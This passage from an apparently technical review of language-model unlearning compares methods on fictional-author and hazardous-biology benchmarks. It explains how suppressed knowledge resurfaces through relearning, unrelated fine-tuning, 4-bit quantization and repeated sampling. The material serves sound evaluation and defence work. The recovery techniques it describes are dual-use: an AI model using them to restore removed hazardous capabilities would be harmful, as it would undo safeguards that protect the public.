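| IDK+GD | 0.00 | 0.82 | 24.8% | 74.5% | 32.4% |
| IDK+AP | 0.53 | 0.82 | 33.6% | 73.2% | 27.1% |

ME+GD and IDK+AP again performed best, but both weakened the model. IDK+AP cut TriviaQA accuracy by a third and had the lowest TruthfulQA score in the table. ME+GD lowered the mathematics score by six points. On the neighbours held back for testing, the starting model's answers implied the correct fact 63% of the time, compared with 49% for ME+GD and 44% for IDK+AP. After removing 20 people this way, a developer would have a model that answered most questions about similar people wrongly or unhelpfully.

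All the methods except ME+GD did badly on TriviaQA. Yuan and colleagues suspect that its short questions and answers look too much like the forget set. TruthfulQA is less informative, since the model trained with GA+GD scored higher than the starting model despite losing most of its ability in mathematics.

NPO's results again depend on the measure. Only 7% of its answers about the forgotten people implied the true fact, but its forget efficacy was low, mainly because its wrong answers were similar to the right ones in wording and meaning. More seriously, only 13% of its answers about the neighbours were correct.

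Low-rank adapters reduced much of the side damage. With them, IDK+AP scored 47.1% on TriviaQA and 36.2% on TruthfulQA, with almost the same utility and forget efficacy as before. Another adapter run, labelled GD, apparently used the retain loss without a forget loss. Its utility was only 0.48, compared with 0.61 for the starting model. Much of ME+GD's drop in utility may therefore come from fine-tuning on a small set of neighbours rather than from forgetting.

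### Whether other researchers find the same ranking

Yuan and colleagues designed the two winning methods and three of the scores used to rank them. Reruns by other groups are therefore more useful than extra precision in the original results.

*SEPS* (Jeung, Yoon and No, 2025) tested ten methods on TOFU with the same Llama-2 model. It kept the names "model utility" and "forget efficacy" but averaged different scores, including a language model's judgement of each answer. ME+GD had a utility of 0.72, 0.68 and 0.70 on the three tasks and a forget efficacy of 0.97 on each. IDK+AP had a utility of 0.68, 0.66 and 0.61 and a forget efficacy between 0.73 and 0.77. No other refusal method came close to IDK+AP's utility at 5%. The original ranking largely held for questions asked one at a time.

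The order of the two winners is less certain. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) used a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, and combined maximum entropy (ME) with a KL retain loss. At 1% and 5%, this combination had a better average of utility and forget efficacy than IDK+AP. At 10%, its forget efficacy fell to 43%, compared with 66% for IDK+AP, while their utilities were nearly equal. Yuan and colleagues had measured 97% for ME with KL on Llama 2, though with lower utility. The model and the training settings both differed, so it isn't clear which caused the difference. The 2026 paper's own method had the best average on all three tasks.

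The 2026 comparison by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tests only untargeted methods, so it provides no evidence about refusals. It checks whether entropy-based forgetting still beats NPO when a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, judges the answers. The judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for leakage on the forget set, and for accuracy and fluency on the retain set. The results below are for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the 10% task. The last column combines the three scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

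| Method | Leakage (lower is better) | Retained accuracy | Retained fluency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.66 | 1.16 | 1.43 | 0.65 |
| NPO | 0.61 | 1.52 | 1.99 | 0.80 |
| RMU | 0.85 | 1.70 | 1.99 | 0.77 |
| PDU | 0.01 | 1.73 | 1.95 | 0.94 |
| BLADE | 0.03 | 1.84 | 1.99 | 0.97 |

BLADE and PDU, which both flatten predictions, leaked almost nothing and did the least damage. The gap was wider on the 1% task, with leakage of 0.01 for BLADE, 0.62 for PDU and 1.23 for NPO. This supports the finding that entropy-based methods disclose less than NPO. BLADE sometimes answers forget-set questions with strings of meaningless tokens, but this doesn't lower its forget efficacy score or its fluency score, because the judge rated fluency only on the retain set.

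Toufikuzzaman and colleagues were also testing their own method, and they ran most of its rivals with a toolkit's default settings. SimNPO, for example, left the true answers with an average probability of about 0.9 on this model, so it had unlearned very little. The closest test of plain ME+GD is a single run on the Harry Potter books, where removing BLADE's entropy clamp lowered the combined score only from 0.82 to 0.78.

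### Forgotten and retained questions in the same prompt

All these results come from questions asked separately. A user may instead write, "What did Maren Oduya's mother do for a living, and what did Tobias Renck's mother do?" The model should withhold the answer about Oduya and give the one about Renck. Jeung and colleagues tested such pairs in both orders. Let $\bar R$ be the average score on the retained question over the two orders, and $\bar F$ the average score on the forgotten question, where a high score means an answer close to the truth. Their separability score is

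$$\text{SEPS}=\max(\bar R-\bar F,\;0)$$

A model that answers every retained question and no forgotten ones scores 1. If it refuses everything, or answers everything, it scores about 0.

| Method | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA+GD | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| NPO+GD | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| ME+GD | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| DPO+GD | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| IDK+GD | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
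| IDK+AP | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

ME+GD loses its lead when one prompt asks about both Oduya and Renck. The model does not reveal the information about Oduya, but it also fails on the question about Renck, whichever comes first, so the user gets no useful answer. Its training made predictions random whenever forget-set text appears and did not train it to recover within the same prompt.

IDK+AP has the best score in every column, though 0.15 is still poor. Refusal training taught the model to handle exactly one question per prompt, so it tends to answer the first question and refuse the second. This happens to be correct when the question about Renck comes first and the one about Oduya second. In the opposite order, the model reveals the fact about Oduya and refuses to discuss Renck. When both questions were about forgotten authors, the refusal-trained models answered the first more accurately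 than they answered the second when both were about retained authors. For Oduya, this failure is worse than ME+GD's, since anyone can ask two questions at once.

To fix this, Jeung and colleagues train on prompts that combine a forgotten and a retained question, in both orders. Their version of IDK pairs the correct answer to the retained question with a refusal of the forgotten one. On the 1% task, it raised separability to 0.55. Their version of ME flattens predictions only on the forgotten question and its answer, and uses a KL term to keep predictions on the rest of the prompt close to the original model's. It reached only 0.18, mostly because it still performed poorly when the forgotten question came first.

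They then tested 180 prompts, each combining up to four retained and four forgotten questions. Most of the older methods either answered everything or refused everything, while the two mixed-prompt versions still distinguished between the two kinds of question. On single questions, the extra training gave slightly lower utility and forget efficacy than some of the best methods. The training covers only lists of questions within one prompt, and Jeung and colleagues did not test conversations in which a user returns to Oduya after several turns.

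## Both paradigms tested on hazardous biology

A developer who removes dangerous biology wants the model to lose a whole field of knowledge, not just the answers to twenty questions about one person. Fan and colleagues tested twelve unlearning methods on this task, using WMDP's biology questions and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same model from which Yuan and colleagues removed knowledge about real people. They measured both forgetting and general ability with multiple-choice questions and with questions the model answered in writing, and the methods rank differently on the two formats.

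### The methods and their training

Five of the twelve methods are divergence-driven: gradient difference (GradDiff), NPO, SimNPO and two extensions of NPO (NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM). Four misalign representations: RMU, representation rerouting (RR) and two extensions of RMU (RMU+LAT and TAR). The refusal family consists of ELM, DPO with refusals and IDK+AP. Researchers designed the NPO and RMU extensions to make the forgotten knowledge harder to recover.

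The benchmark's twelve methods do not include maximum entropy, so its results cannot show whether ME+GD would work as well for a field of knowledge as it did for facts about real people.

The standard run had 125 steps with four examples per step, so the model saw at most 500 different forget-set examples. The forget set was plain text about biosecurity, and the retain set was Wikitext. Refusal training needs questions to refuse, so Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the forget text as questions and answers. They tuned the learning rate, the retain weight $\lambda$ and, for methods such as NPO and DPO, $\beta$. For other methods they took the settings from an earlier study by Che and colleagues, so they did not tune all the methods equally.

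### What a wrong choice can mean

According to Gu and colleagues, the software that scores a multiple-choice test compares the probabilities the model gives to the four options and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. The model doesn't write anything, so even one that could no longer form a sentence would appear to choose an option.

Suppose a harmless question asks which organ pumps blood, and the options are A (liver), B (heart), C (lung) and D (kidney). Here are three invented models that all "choose" D:

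| Model | A | B | C | D | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has lost the knowledge | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Has reordered the options | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Is broken | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.99995 |

All three models get the question wrong, so they count as equally successful at forgetting when measured by multiple-choice accuracy. The first scores the options almost equally, as a model that never learned the fact might. The second still scores the heart well above the liver and the lung, so it may have kept some of the knowledge. The third would almost certainly output something other than A, B, C or D if asked the question.

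This scoring can also hide damage to general ability, because MMLU is scored the same way. If the broken model assigned the 0.00002 to B instead of D, it would get full marks for the question despite being unable to write the answer.

NPO scored 28% on WMDP biology and RMU scored 27%. The test has 1,273 questions, according to *ICCU* (2026), so a model that guessed at random would usually score between about 22.6% and 27.4%. By this measure, the two methods were about equally effective, and both removed almost all of the tested knowledge.

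Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model that has memorized a fact may do as well on a WMDP question as one that understands the concept behind it. They add that the questions don't test whether the model would give timely, helpful information to a malicious user who is planning or carrying out an attack. They warn that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety, and suggest that tests based on open-ended conversation may work better for future models.

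Another difficulty is that the forget set may not contain the knowledge the questions test. *SHRED* (2026) searched the forget text for keywords of at least seven characters from each correct answer. It found at least one keyword for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Many of these matches were coincidental, such as a common word unrelated to the fact being tested. *SHRED* concludes that a substantial share of WMDP questions depend on knowledge outside the forget text.

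Removing only what the model learned from that text might therefore leave its accuracy well above 25%. A method that reaches 25% has also affected knowledge from other sources. Li and colleagues partly intended this, but low accuracy doesn't show whether the forgetting spread through hazardous biology specifically or the training disrupted the model more generally.

### Scoring the answers that models write

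For the other test of forgetting, Fan and colleagues had each model write its answer. Two worked examples before the question showed the expected format, such as "C. tiger". They used the same entailment score as Yuan and colleagues, which is the share of written answers that imply the correct one.

| Method | Family | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 0.70 |
| GradDiff | Divergence-driven | 0.03 |
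| NPO | Divergence-driven | 0.02 |
| SimNPO | Divergence-driven | 0.00 |
| RMU | Representation misalignment | 0.16 |
| RR | Representation misalignment | 0.18 |
| ELM | Refusal | 0.38 |
| DPO | Refusal | 0.24 |
| IDK+AP | Refusal | 0.07 |

NPO and RMU had nearly the same multiple-choice accuracy, but their scores here differ by a factor of eight. The divergence-driven methods have the three lowest scores. The refusal methods vary most, from 0.07 to 0.38.

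Fan and colleagues describe DPO as the best refusal method on written answers, but IDK+AP has a much lower score in their table. By these figures, IDK+AP was the refusal method that best prevented correct answers, and DPO's advantage was in general ability.

They also checked the scoring with three judges instead of one. This reduces the risk that one judge's quirks produced the result, but it cannot correct for a problem in the prompts, because all the judges read answers to the same ones.

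The prompts still list the four options, so the test is less open than an ordinary conversation. A model that knew nothing about biology but followed the format would guess at random and score about 0.25. A score close to zero therefore can't come from ignorance alone. The model must often be refusing, writing nonsense or systematically avoiding the correct option. If the goal is to resemble a model that never saw the hazardous text, SimNPO's 0.00 is a worse result than 0.25 would be.

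DPO's 0.24 is ambiguous for a different reason. The model could be guessing on every question, or it could be refusing about 66% of them and answering the rest as accurately as the original did, since $0.34\times0.70\approx0.24$. The second possibility would be far more dangerous, because a user who got past the refusals would find the knowledge intact.

The worked examples may also put refusal training at a disadvantage. Both show a model choosing an option, which encourages the unlearned model to do the same. Without them, DPO and ELM might refuse more often and score lower.

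### The damage to general ability

Fan and colleagues measured general ability with three multiple-choice tests, MMLU, TruthfulQA and MathQA. They also used GSM8K and IFEval, which require written answers. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions.

NPO did about as well as RMU on the average of three multiple-choice tests but much worse on the writing tests. Fan and colleagues call this over-forgetting, because the model lost some of its ability to write about subjects it wasn't meant to forget. The multiple-choice average also understates the damage. On MMLU, NPO scored 46% and RMU scored 60%, but that 14-point gap changes the average by less than 5 points, which small differences on the other two tests can offset.

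Unlike the divergence-driven methods, DPO kept the model's IFEval and GSM8K scores close to those of the original. The model could still follow instructions and write out solutions to mathematics problems, which matters more to most users than answering multiple-choice questions. Its MMLU accuracy was not clearly better than with the divergence-driven methods, which Fan and colleagues believe is why earlier researchers saw no advantage in DPO.

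The refusal methods were weakest on multiple-choice forgetting, leaving models with higher accuracy than the other families did. A multiple-choice test gives the model no chance to refuse, so training that has only made "I don't know" a more likely reply may barely change how the model ranks A, B, C and D. High accuracy is therefore evidence that the model still stores the knowledge, even when its written answers don't reveal it. Fan and colleagues argue that this result made refusal methods less popular than they should be, because it doesn't measure how the model behaves when it writes.

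Making RMU harder to reverse had a cost as well. TAR scored markedly lower than plain RMU on the writing tests.

### Suppressed options and reordered options

Fan and colleagues wanted to find out how NPO and RMU reached the same accuracy so differently. For the WMDP questions, they compared the logits of the four option letters with those of the model's four most likely tokens.

NPO pushed the logits of A, B, C and D close to zero and made them nearly identical, while its most likely tokens had much higher logits than the most likely tokens of the original model or RMU. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the option letters are improbable because their logits are far below those of the top tokens, not because they are near zero. If one token has a logit 20 higher than an option's, the option's probability is at most about two in a billion. The multiple-choice software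 still compares the four letters, even though the model would almost never print any of them.

The top tokens under NPO were meaningless. In one example, both unlearned models chose the same wrong option when the software read their probabilities. When they had to write an answer, the NPO model repeated "@nate" and the RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone". The NPO model thus resembles the broken model in the heart example, although its probabilities for the option letters were closer to equal.

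RMU left the option letters at about the same overall level as in the original model but changed their ranking. It resembles the model that prefers D but still gives B some probability. This fits its higher entailment score, since RMU sometimes still ranks the right option first and can write it out. But the RMU sample shows that its writing on forgotten subjects also suffers, and its score of 0.16 is below chance.

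The logits explain why NPO is so effective at preventing correct answers about hazardous biology, but they don't fully explain why it also makes the model worse at mathematics and following instructions. One likely reason is that the retain set contained only encyclopedia text from Wikitext, which helps the model keep writing encyclopedia prose but does little to preserve its ability to solve problems step by step. RMU used the same kind of retain set and did less damage, perhaps because it normally changes only three layers and keeps the hidden states for retained text close to their original values.

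### The overall ranking

Fan and colleagues then averaged multiple-choice accuracy and the entailment score to measure forgetting, and averaged the two kinds of ability test to measure utility. Considering forgetting and utility together, they rank representation misalignment first (its best method was RMU), refusal training second (DPO) and divergence-driven methods last (SimNPO).

The divergence-driven methods rank last overall despite forgetting the most. NPO's average of accuracy and entailment is 0.15, about 0.07 lower than RMU's, which means it forgets more. But it trails RMU by twice that much on MMLU alone, and it also does worse on the writing tests. A developer who cared only about keeping the model from giving correct biology answers would rank the methods in the opposite order.

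The ranking also depends on counting multiple-choice and written answers equally. Refusal training would rank lower for a developer who plans to publish the model's weights, because multiple-choice accuracy would matter more. DPO looks better for a chat service, where users see only the written answers.

A single setting can also favour one method by chance, because a developer can usually get more forgetting by accepting more damage to utility. Fan and colleagues also plotted forgetting against utility for RMU, SimNPO and DPO. These curves can show whether one method is better at every strength of unlearning or only at the one tested. The ranking does not account for attempts to recover the knowledge. Fan and colleagues tested those separately and found that they change the order of the families.

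### Why IDK+AP does worse here than on real people

When Yuan and colleagues removed knowledge of real people from the same model, its utility was 0.53 with IDK+AP and zero with DPO plus a cross-entropy retain loss. On hazardous biology, however, DPO preserved much of the model's general ability and IDK+AP preserved markedly less. IDK+AP was still effective at preventing correct answers about the hazardous material.

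Fan and colleagues blame the IDK part of the loss, which they think raises the probability of refusals too aggressively. They suggest DPO is gentler because it trains the model to prefer a refusal over the old answer. IDK+AP also trains on refusals, so having a desired answer can't by itself explain the difference. A more specific explanation is how quickly each method's training signal weakens.

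When the first word of a refusal has reached a probability of 0.5, the IDK loss still pushes it up at half strength. DPO's weight can fall much sooner. In the earlier example, where the refusal became $10^{10}$ times as likely relative to the old answer, the weight fell from 0.5 to 0.09 with $\beta=0.1$, but would fall only to 0.44 with $\beta=0.01$. Fan and colleagues searched over this range, so the drop in weight can explain DPO's advantage only if the $\beta$ they chose was near 0.1.

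They tested their explanation by training with DPO for a few epochs and then switching to IDK+AP. This warm start preserved more utility than IDK+AP alone and still produced effective forgetting. They reason that refusals are very different from what the model would normally say about the forget set, and that DPO makes this change more gradually. When IDK+AP starts, refusals are already fairly likely, so its first steps are smaller. Chatbot developers usually do the reverse, fine-tuning on example answers before applying DPO.

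The warm start supports the idea that the abrupt early training causes much of the damage, but it doesn't explain why the damage was so much smaller when Yuan and colleagues used IDK+AP on data about real people without a warm start. The two experiments used the same base model, so the difference must come from the data, the training settings or the utility measure.

The data may explain this, though neither group tested it. Yuan and colleagues used questions about other people as the retain set, so the model had to use the name to decide which of two similar questions to refuse. In the biology experiment, GPT-4o turned the forget text into questions, while the retain set came from Wikitext. If the retained passages stayed as plain text, the only questions in training were ones the model had to refuse. It could then satisfy both losses by learning to refuse questions in general while still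 producing normal prose after plain text.

The answer preservation loss would do little to prevent this, because a model is already unlikely to interrupt an encyclopedia article with "I don't know". When Yuan and colleagues removed TOFU authors in stages, refusals also spread to kinds of questions the retain set didn't cover.

DPO used the same kind of data and kept its writing ability, so the retain text cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps the data made a general habit of refusing easy to learn, but only IDK+AP trained the model strongly enough to learn it. GPT-4o's conversion may also have contributed if the generated questions were broader or more uniform than questions about named people. Rerunning IDK+AP on WMDP with questions and answers about harmless biology as the retain set would directly test the retain text's role. If utility recovered without a warm start, the retain text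 would be the main cause.

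## Whether the forgotten knowledge can be recovered

A model can fail every question about a subject while its weights still hold the answers. RMU usually changes three layers and leaves the later ones unchanged, and IDK fine-tuning mainly changes how a reply begins. After either method, a small further change to the model might bring the answers back. A test that only scores the unlearned model's answers can't detect whether they are recoverable.

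The danger depends on how people can access the model. Anyone who downloads published weights can fine-tune or compress them. Users of a chat service can't, but they can ask the same question many times or try adversarial prompts. Fan and colleagues found that models that resist such prompts also tend to resist relearning. Refusals can also reveal what the model forgot, as in the earlier case of Maren Oduya.

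### Training on some forgotten facts and testing others

Relearning means fine-tuning an unlearned model on a little data from the forget domain to see whether the knowledge returns. However, the new data may teach the fact again. If a tester trains the model on "Her mother was a lighthouse keeper" and it then correctly gives the mother's job, the answer is not evidence that the model knew the fact beforehand.

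Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by splitting the forgotten facts. After the model unlearns all of them, the tester fine-tunes it on one part and tests it on the rest. The facts are chosen so that relearning some doesn't help the model guess the others. One of their datasets, for example, contains the years of unrelated twentieth-century events. If the model's accuracy on the untrained events rises well above guessing, it must still have stored those dates. In their tests, this procedure recovered about 88% of the accuracy that the models had before unlearning.

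Recovering the knowledge shows that it was still there, but failing to recover it is weaker evidence that it is gone, because the tester may have used too little data or the wrong kind of training.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) reached a similar conclusion about RMU. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had suppressed, as did removing certain directions from the model's internal activations. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model virology, so the knowledge must have survived. Łucki and colleagues therefore questioned whether unlearning had a real advantage over ordinary safety training. Much of the later work on robust unlearning responds to these two papers.

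### Relearning compared with unrelated fine-tuning

Fan and colleagues tested both relearning and unrelated fine-tuning on their twelve unlearned models. Relearning used at most 400 examples from the biology forget set, while unrelated fine-tuning used up to 8,000 examples of school mathematics, film-review sentiment or pairs of sentences in which one may imply the other. Relearning restored more of the knowledge with a twentieth of the data.

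Among methods without special protection, the divergence-driven methods (GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO) generally resisted relearning better than RMU, representation rerouting, ELM or DPO. After fine-tuning on unrelated data, RMU was more robust than NPO, as measured by multiple-choice accuracy, and DPO was the most robust refusal method. DPO had no consistent advantage under relearning.

Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison of NPO and RMU on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives WMDP scores, and a higher score means more of the hazardous knowledge is available.

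| Stage | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| After training on mathematics | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| After training on film reviews | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| After training on sentence pairs | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| After relearning | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Mathematics problems contain no virology, so the NPO model's rise from 0.36 to 0.60 has to come from knowledge that was still in the weights. Training on sentence pairs restored as much as training on the forget text. A likely reason is that NPO had damaged the model's general ability to answer questions, including all of its measured ability in written mathematics. Training on any task might repair some of that damage and so bring back the biology answers. RMU had left general ability mostly intact, so unrelated training had less to repair.

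Fine-tuning can accidentally restore forgotten facts in the same way. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where training on similarly structured questions about other fictional authors brought back names that a model had stopped producing. A developer who removed Oduya from a model could therefore bring her back by training it on more novelists.

The relearning scores are harder to interpret because Fan and colleagues trained on the forget set, without Deeb and Roger's split. The keyword search in *SHRED* suggested that the forget set contains some of the answers, so part of the gain may come from learning them anew rather than recovering them. The scores still show how little training is needed to restore the capability, which a developer who publishes the weights needs to know.

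### Resistance or collapse

A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has broken it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) gave unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same small amount of relearning on 50 documents from the forget set. Before unlearning, the model scored 69.8% on WMDP biology and 65.7% on general knowledge. The last column of the table shows the accuracy regained, averaged over biology and cybersecurity.

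| Method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after relearning | General knowledge after unlearning | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% | 0.27 |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% | 0.30 |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% | 0.16 |
| SimNPO | 50.2% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 0.17 |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 64.1% | 0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% | 0.00 |
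| GradDiff | 24.7% | 27.2% | 24.0% | 0.00 |

The DPO and Adaptive RMU models both ended up close to their original biology score, as did the other three models that still worked. DPO looks five times as robust as Adaptive RMU in the last column because it had forgotten little and so had little to regain. The overall robustness ranking by Fan and colleagues has the same problem, since it is based on how far scores rise after an attack.

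Models trained with gradient ascent or GradDiff regained almost none of the forgotten knowledge, but their general knowledge was also at the level of guessing. This catastrophic collapse gives no evidence that training removed biology knowledge in particular.

TRIAGE tries to detect the difference inside the model. For a collection of texts $C$, it measures how sensitive the prediction loss is to each weight $\theta_i$:

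$$F_i(C;\theta)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

It then compares these sensitivities before and after unlearning:

$$\text{shift}(C)=\frac{\|F(C;\theta_{\text{ref}})-F(C;\theta)\|}{\|F(C;\theta_{\text{ref}})\|}$$

RMU shifted the model by 7.1% on hazardous text and 0.2% on Wikipedia text. Gradient ascent shifted it by 4.2% and 15.3%, so it disturbed general text more than its target. Three other methods shifted the model by less than 0.1% on hazardous text, and the model regained almost nothing because these methods had barely changed it.

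The shift measures how the weights respond to a text, not whether they still hold its content. In Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent also reduced general accuracy to the level of guessing, yet relearning raised forget-set accuracy by 0.17, a little over half of what the model had lost. A model may therefore keep part of the knowledge even when its general accuracy has collapsed.

These results also complicate the finding that NPO resists relearning better than RMU. In Ataee and Triantafillou's tests, the NPO and RMU models both regained nearly all of their lost biology accuracy. However, their NPO model had forgotten much less than the one Fan and colleagues tested (52.9% accuracy in biology, compared with 28%) and had kept more general ability. NPO's stronger resistance in Fan and colleagues' comparison may therefore come partly from greater damage to the model. But Ataee and Triantafillou tested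 only one amount of relearning, and a smaller amount might have shown a difference between the methods.

### Why relearning works so quickly

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* traces the quick recovery to the directions in which unlearning changes a model's internal activations. Principal component analysis separates the variation in these activations across the forget set into directions called components. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. The paper suggests that dominant components carry structure common to many examples, while minor ones carry details specific to a few. In Oduya's case, a dominant component might reflect that a text is a novelist's biography, and a minor one might help distinguish her mother from Tobias Renck's.

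When the researchers unlearned data with gradient ascent and other losses, most of the change fell along the dominant components. They then measured how much of each change relearning reversed. If $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the activations in the original, unlearned and relearned models, and $v_k$ is the direction of component $k$, the recovery ratio is

$$\frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle}$$

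The ratio is 1 if relearning fully reverses the change and 0 if the change remains. The dominant components often had ratios above 0.9, and the minor components had much lower ones.

A simplified mathematical analysis predicts this pattern. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$, $T$ the number of relearning steps and $c$ a constant, the ratio is approximately

$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

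Suppose $c\,\sigma_k^2=0.1$ for a dominant component. After 50 steps, relearning has reversed 99% of the change in that component, but only 5% of the change in a component with a hundredth of the variance. The analysis treats the model as approximately linear near its starting point, so the exact amounts are less reliable than the overall pattern.

The paper's remedy is minor component unlearning (MCU), which removes the dominant directions before computing the forget loss. The experiments used Deeb and Roger's split, relearning on 80% of the forgotten material and testing on the other 20%. They combined MCU with RMU and with MLP Breaking, a loss that pushes the outputs of the feed-forward blocks towards right angles with their original values. Some runs also used CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradient itself. Each cell shows Llama-3.1-8B's WMDP accuracy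 before and after relearning.

| Method | Cybersecurity (original 57.6%) | Biology (original 64.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% → 53.9% | 28.0% → 48.7% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% → 50.5% | 27.9% → 47.6% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% → 43.3% | 32.2% → 39.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% |

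Adding MCU alone to RMU made little difference. MCU helped much more when combined with CIR, and the best version scored close to random guessing in biology while keeping almost all of the model's general knowledge.

Cybersecurity accuracy after relearning was 31.6% when the researchers removed dominant directions and 37.6% when they removed the same number of random ones, which supports the choice of dominant directions. They also report that accuracy rose by 5.7 points during relearning for dominant directions and 17.7 for random ones, but this exaggerates the difference. The random version started at 19.9%, below what guessing would achieve, so part of its rise was a return to chance.

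### Compressing the weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. People do this routinely, so it can restore forgotten knowledge without anyone intending an attack. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.31 to 0.33. If quantization then rounds weights to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.3 and the change is lost.

Fan and colleagues compressed NPO and RMU models to 8-bit and 4-bit precision. The MUSE scores measure knowledge of the Harry Potter books the models should have forgotten and of the related material they should have retained.

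| Score | Method | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE Books, forgotten knowledge | NPO | 2.10 | 2.12 | 30.30 |
| MUSE Books, forgotten knowledge | RMU | 24.44 | 24.06 | 8.16 |
| MUSE Books, retained knowledge | NPO | 55.31 | 52.89 | 48.79 |
| MUSE Books, retained knowledge | RMU | 59.55 | 55.80 | 25.84 |
| WMDP accuracy | NPO | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| WMDP accuracy | RMU | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
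| MMLU accuracy | NPO | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| MMLU accuracy | RMU | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

When compressed to 4 bits, the NPO model recovered much of its knowledge of the books. Compression made the RMU model worse at answering questions about the books in general. Its retained knowledge fell by more than half, so its lower score on the forgotten material does not show better unlearning.

On WMDP, quantization restored almost none of the forgotten knowledge. Unlearning may have changed the weights too much for rounding to undo. That would fit the NPO model's lower MMLU accuracy, but the experiment didn't test it. Developers can't assume that a method that withstands quantization after removing one kind of knowledge will withstand it after removing another.

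### Asking the same question many times

As Scholten and colleagues pointed out, a test that always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding) can miss leaks that appear when a chatbot samples its answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues measure this with leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ answers to the same question:

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\Big]$$

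Here $S_j$ is the score of the $j$-th answer. With a score of 1 for an answer that implies the true one and 0 otherwise, leak@k is the chance that at least one of the $k$ answers leaks the fact. To estimate it, they sampled 200 answers to each question. If $c$ of these leak the fact, the estimate is

$$1-\binom{200-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{200}{k}$$

A single leaking answer among the 200 gives 0.005 for one sample but 0.64 for 128 samples.

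They applied the metric to TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, sampling from its full range of possible tokens.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| NPO with an entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.764 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
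| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

For one author born in Tel Aviv, the model unlearned with NPO gave the invented name "Amos Golan" when it sampled only from the most likely tokens. When it sampled from all tokens, at least one of its 128 answers gave the correct name, Moshe Ben-David. Reisizadeh and colleagues explain that the first sensitive token is often the main obstacle, and once the model produces it, the rest of the answer becomes very likely. Sampling only from the most likely tokens kept leakage almost constant as the number of answers grew, so a developer who controls the chat service can reduce this risk without changing the model.

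The retrained model also reached 0.622, through guesses alone. NPO's excess over that score, about 0.12, is therefore better evidence of remaining knowledge than its full score of 0.745, which doesn't mean that it retained three quarters of the facts. BLUR-NPO, an extension of NPO, leaked less than the retrained model.

A lucky guess may not disclose much either. If a user asks about Oduya's mother 128 times and sees "lighthouse keeper" once among dozens of other occupations, the user can't tell from the responses that it is the true answer. Leak@k doesn't distinguish this from a case where "lighthouse keeper" appears far more often than any other occupation and the user can work out that it is true.

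The entropy penalty proposed by Scholten and colleagues didn't reduce leakage here.

Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, RULE, samples the model's answers during unlearning and adds to the forget set any that leak the forgotten knowledge, so the model also unlearns paraphrases missing from the original data. Built on GradDiff, RULE nearly eliminated leakage and scored 0.397 on retained questions, compared with 0.369 for the original model.

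Repeated sampling on hazardous biology questions increased leakage from the model unlearned with RMU, but the NPO model's multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 26%. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model selected it more than 90% of the time. However, it hadn't learned to answer "I don't know" when writing freely, and produced gibberish instead.

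### Training models to resist recovery

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains the model to keep the forget loss low even after a small change to the weights. If $\delta$ is that change and $\rho$ its largest permitted size, the objective is

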